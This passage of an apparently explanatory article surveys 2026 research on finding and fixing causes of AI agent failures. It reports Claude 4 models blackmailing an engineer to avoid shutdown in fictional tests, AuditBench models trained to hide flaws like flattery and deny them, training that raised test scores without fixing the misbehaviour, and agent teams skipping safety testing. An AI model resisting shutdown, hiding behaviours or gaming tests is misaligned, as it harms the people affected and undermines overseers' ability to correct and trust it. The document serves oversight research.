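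They also reran customer-service tasks to look for a step after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. In most of the others, the agent had given up too early, and the label marked where it gave up. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance. A model could therefore score well on many of these tests by naming the step where the failure became visible.

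Rerunning a task with one step changed is a better test. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes the general method, which is to delete or replace a step, let the agent continue from there, and compare the result with the original. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent choose the step again and measures how the outcome probabilities shift. In *CausalFlow* (2026), 68% to 84% of the steps its method flagged as causes had at least one replacement that turned failure into success.

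### Whether the correction works

An agent may also succeed on a second try with no help. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore subtract the success rate of an unchanged rerun:

causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after repeating the original action.

The experiment used 62 failures by small models doing simulated office work for an online shop. For each failure, a second model read the whole record and could replace one action. The first model then continued alone, five times with the replacement and five times with its original action.

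Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with a causal repair of 51.3 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort. The test was too small to establish that any model was better than another. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because some of them needed more than one correction.

In one failure, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Nine models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with its original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead raised a refund made one step earlier from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five with the original refund. Five attempts are few, but this correction probably did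 harm, as a remedy based on a sign error would.

Agreement among models was a poor guide to which corrections would work. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that most other models chose. This was the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement with other models and causal repair was 0.43.

A correction can succeed without removing the original cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step can make the task succeed, but an overseer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know about step 5, because correcting the payment helps only one customer. Similarly, many working fixes in ACED came without a correct explanation.

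Five models also watched an agent at work and could replace one action before it took effect, without knowing whether the task would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair on the 62 failures dropped from 45.2 points to 30.6, while the other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference between the two. GPT-6.1 Sol made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy, in 81% of these cases, compared with 41% to 48% for the other four models. It also tended to step in early. Making the agent read something may address the cause of a mistake, but the agent can fail to use what it reads and still make the same mistake.

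### Looking for hidden flaws

Someone has to notice a flaw before an assistant can explain it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

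Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Its best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A tool that altered the suspect model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered it to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

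The agent also misread good evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Training that model to disagree with users more often might not reduce its growing enthusiasm.

AuditBench ends when the agent names a behaviour, so it does not test whether the agent can find the cause or a remedy. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect models, averaging 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. It is unclear which group is most like a model that developed a flaw by accident.

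### Raising a test score without fixing the problem

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that resembles the refund example. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. People chose the remedies, but an AI assistant doing that job would face the same choices.

To fix this, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI declined an unethical way of reaching its goal. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers also reasoned about ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

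The test score had indicated a wider problem, and the training mostly improved the score without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

The researchers got better results by training Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This matched the 1% result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best on overall misbehaviour in the audits. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude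 should behave.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to find the cause of the blackmail. The safety training might have rewarded it, other training might have encouraged it by accident, or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. They favour the last explanation because the safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so a model using tools in a dramatic scenario might behave as AIs do in science fiction.

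Two experiments support this explanation. Misbehaviour was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced it. But the training could have helped without removing the original cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. The researchers reject the other two explanations because further reinforcement learning made their models behave better, not worse. That experiment used only tasks meant to make a model less harmful, so it is weak evidence about whether training on other skills had contributed to the misbehaviour.

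### Changing a team

Some remedies change how agents work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They instructed the models to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients the program treated.

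A team of one manager and eight programmers scored 59 points lower than a single agent when every agent was Claude Mythos Preview, and about 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7. With two less capable models, the gap was five points or less. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to try to fix the problems they found.

Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program usually closed the gap, especially when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. Someone reading the records might instead suggest that the agents review each other's work, but the researchers tried several kinds of review, including reviews focused on safety, and none reliably closed the gap.

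The researchers then estimated how much of each gain came from agents testing the program, discovering harm and trying to fix it. They compared the gain before and after adjusting for whether any agent had done these things.

| Compared with the original team | Gain in safety score | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
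| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The gain from group chat could be due to chance. The last column suggests that a safety lead works by getting agents to check the program and fix the problems they find, while a document works differently, perhaps by making each programmer more cautious.

The gains come from an experiment, but the explanation for them was not tested experimentally, because the researchers decided which teams had a safety lead but not which teams tested their program. Teams that tested may have been more careful in other ways, which would make carefulness a confounder. The model that recorded the agents' actions also had each program's final score. It was instructed to rely only on evidence in the transcripts, but the score may still have influenced what it recorded.

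The same two changes together also worked best on a second task, recommending news articles. However, testing, discovering and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. A remedy can therefore work on a new task even if the explanation for it does not hold there. All the models came from Anthropic, so it is unknown whether the remedy works for other developers' models.

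### When the same change has opposite effects

An assistant might also propose steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that the effect of steering can reverse over a conversation. They found a pattern in Google's Gemma 3 27B that distinguished questions whose correct answer was yes from those whose correct answer was no. At the start of a conversation, adding this pattern made the model more likely to answer yes.

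They then steered Gemma with the same pattern after a long conversation in which the AI had claimed spiritual powers and called itself a god. This made Gemma more likely to answer no to questions about that topic. After another long conversation, about whether the AI was conscious, steering still had its original effect.

An overseer who tested the pattern only in short conversations would get the sign wrong in the first long conversation. Testing it in the second long conversation as well would not have revealed the problem. The experiment covers one model and two conversations, so it shows that reversals happen but not how often. Anyone who plans to use steering in long conversations should test it in many of them.

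### Rewarding right answers

Chang (2026) argues in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that rewarding correct answers is not enough to teach an assistant to find real causes. A model that relies on a correlation gets the same reward as one that reasons about causes whenever they give the same answer. The reward then strengthens this shortcut, which will fail when circumstances change.

In Chang's example, a model could learn to predict falling packages from the colour of the shelves, because the red shelves stand near a busy loading dock. Those predictions would fail if somebody moved the red shelves away from the dock.

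The argument holds if the shortcut is right in every training case. But if the shortcut fails in a share d of the cases, while causal reasoning always succeeds, then the average reward for causal reasoning is higher by d. If d is 5%, that is 50 extra rewards in 1,000 cases. So rewarding correct answers can favour causal reasoning if the training includes cases where the shortcut fails.

What developers reward also matters. An assistant rewarded for matching human labels that usually name the last step can succeed by always naming the last step. That shortcut is much less useful if the assistant is rewarded for corrections that work. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol correct only the last step, its causal repair fell from 45.2 points to 28.1. Both kinds of reward depend only on outcomes, but the second depends on the outcome of an intervention. Nobody in these studies trained a model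 on the second kind of reward, so its effect is still unknown.

Chang also proposes letting agents act, and proves that an agent's action on X reveals P(Y | do(X = x)) if nothing that normally determines X affects the action. Agents can easily break this condition. If an agent restarts servers only when they are about to crash, like the firm that sent inspectors in response to incidents, its records will link restarts with crashes. To avoid this, it would have to choose at random which servers to restart.

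Chang only prompts existing models, so the experiments do not test the claim about training. When GPT-5.2 had wrongly accepted a causal claim, asking whether it was sure corrected 24.5% of the errors, while naming the flaw in its reasoning corrected 77.6%. But the message naming the flaw came from the answer key, and an overseer who already knew the flaw would not need the assistant to find it. The right answer was also always to reject the claim.

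### What an overseer can check

The overseer can first ask the assistant to draw its causal graph. The request should be explicit because models often leave out causal doubts when asked for a plan. In the refund case, the graph would have an arrow from "unverified" notes to skipped checks. A person who saw the arrow might ask whether it should run the other way, or what else could make the agent skip a check.

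The assistant should then predict a result that would differ if its graph were wrong. If notes cause skipped checks, forbidding them should lower the rate of skipped checks, perhaps from 20% of cases to 5%. If the step limit is the cause, the rate should stay the same when notes are forbidden but fall when the limit is raised. The overseer needs to count the checks in the log of the agent's actions, because forbidding the notes will make them disappear whichever graph is right.

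To compare the two explanations, the company could randomly assign 1,500 cases to three equal groups, forbidding the notes in one, raising the limit in another and changing nothing in the third. At a 20% rate of skipped checks, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 2.5 percentage points, so the trial would clearly detect a fall to 5%.

Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar routine for training models. They propose a cause, test it by experiment, look for remedies that also improve results on tests unlike the training data, and watch for unexpected effects when they apply the remedy to a large model. For the refund agent, this would mean also testing it on tasks other than refunds. If a higher step limit stops the agent from skipping checks, the "unverified" notes will become rare without anyone forbidding them.
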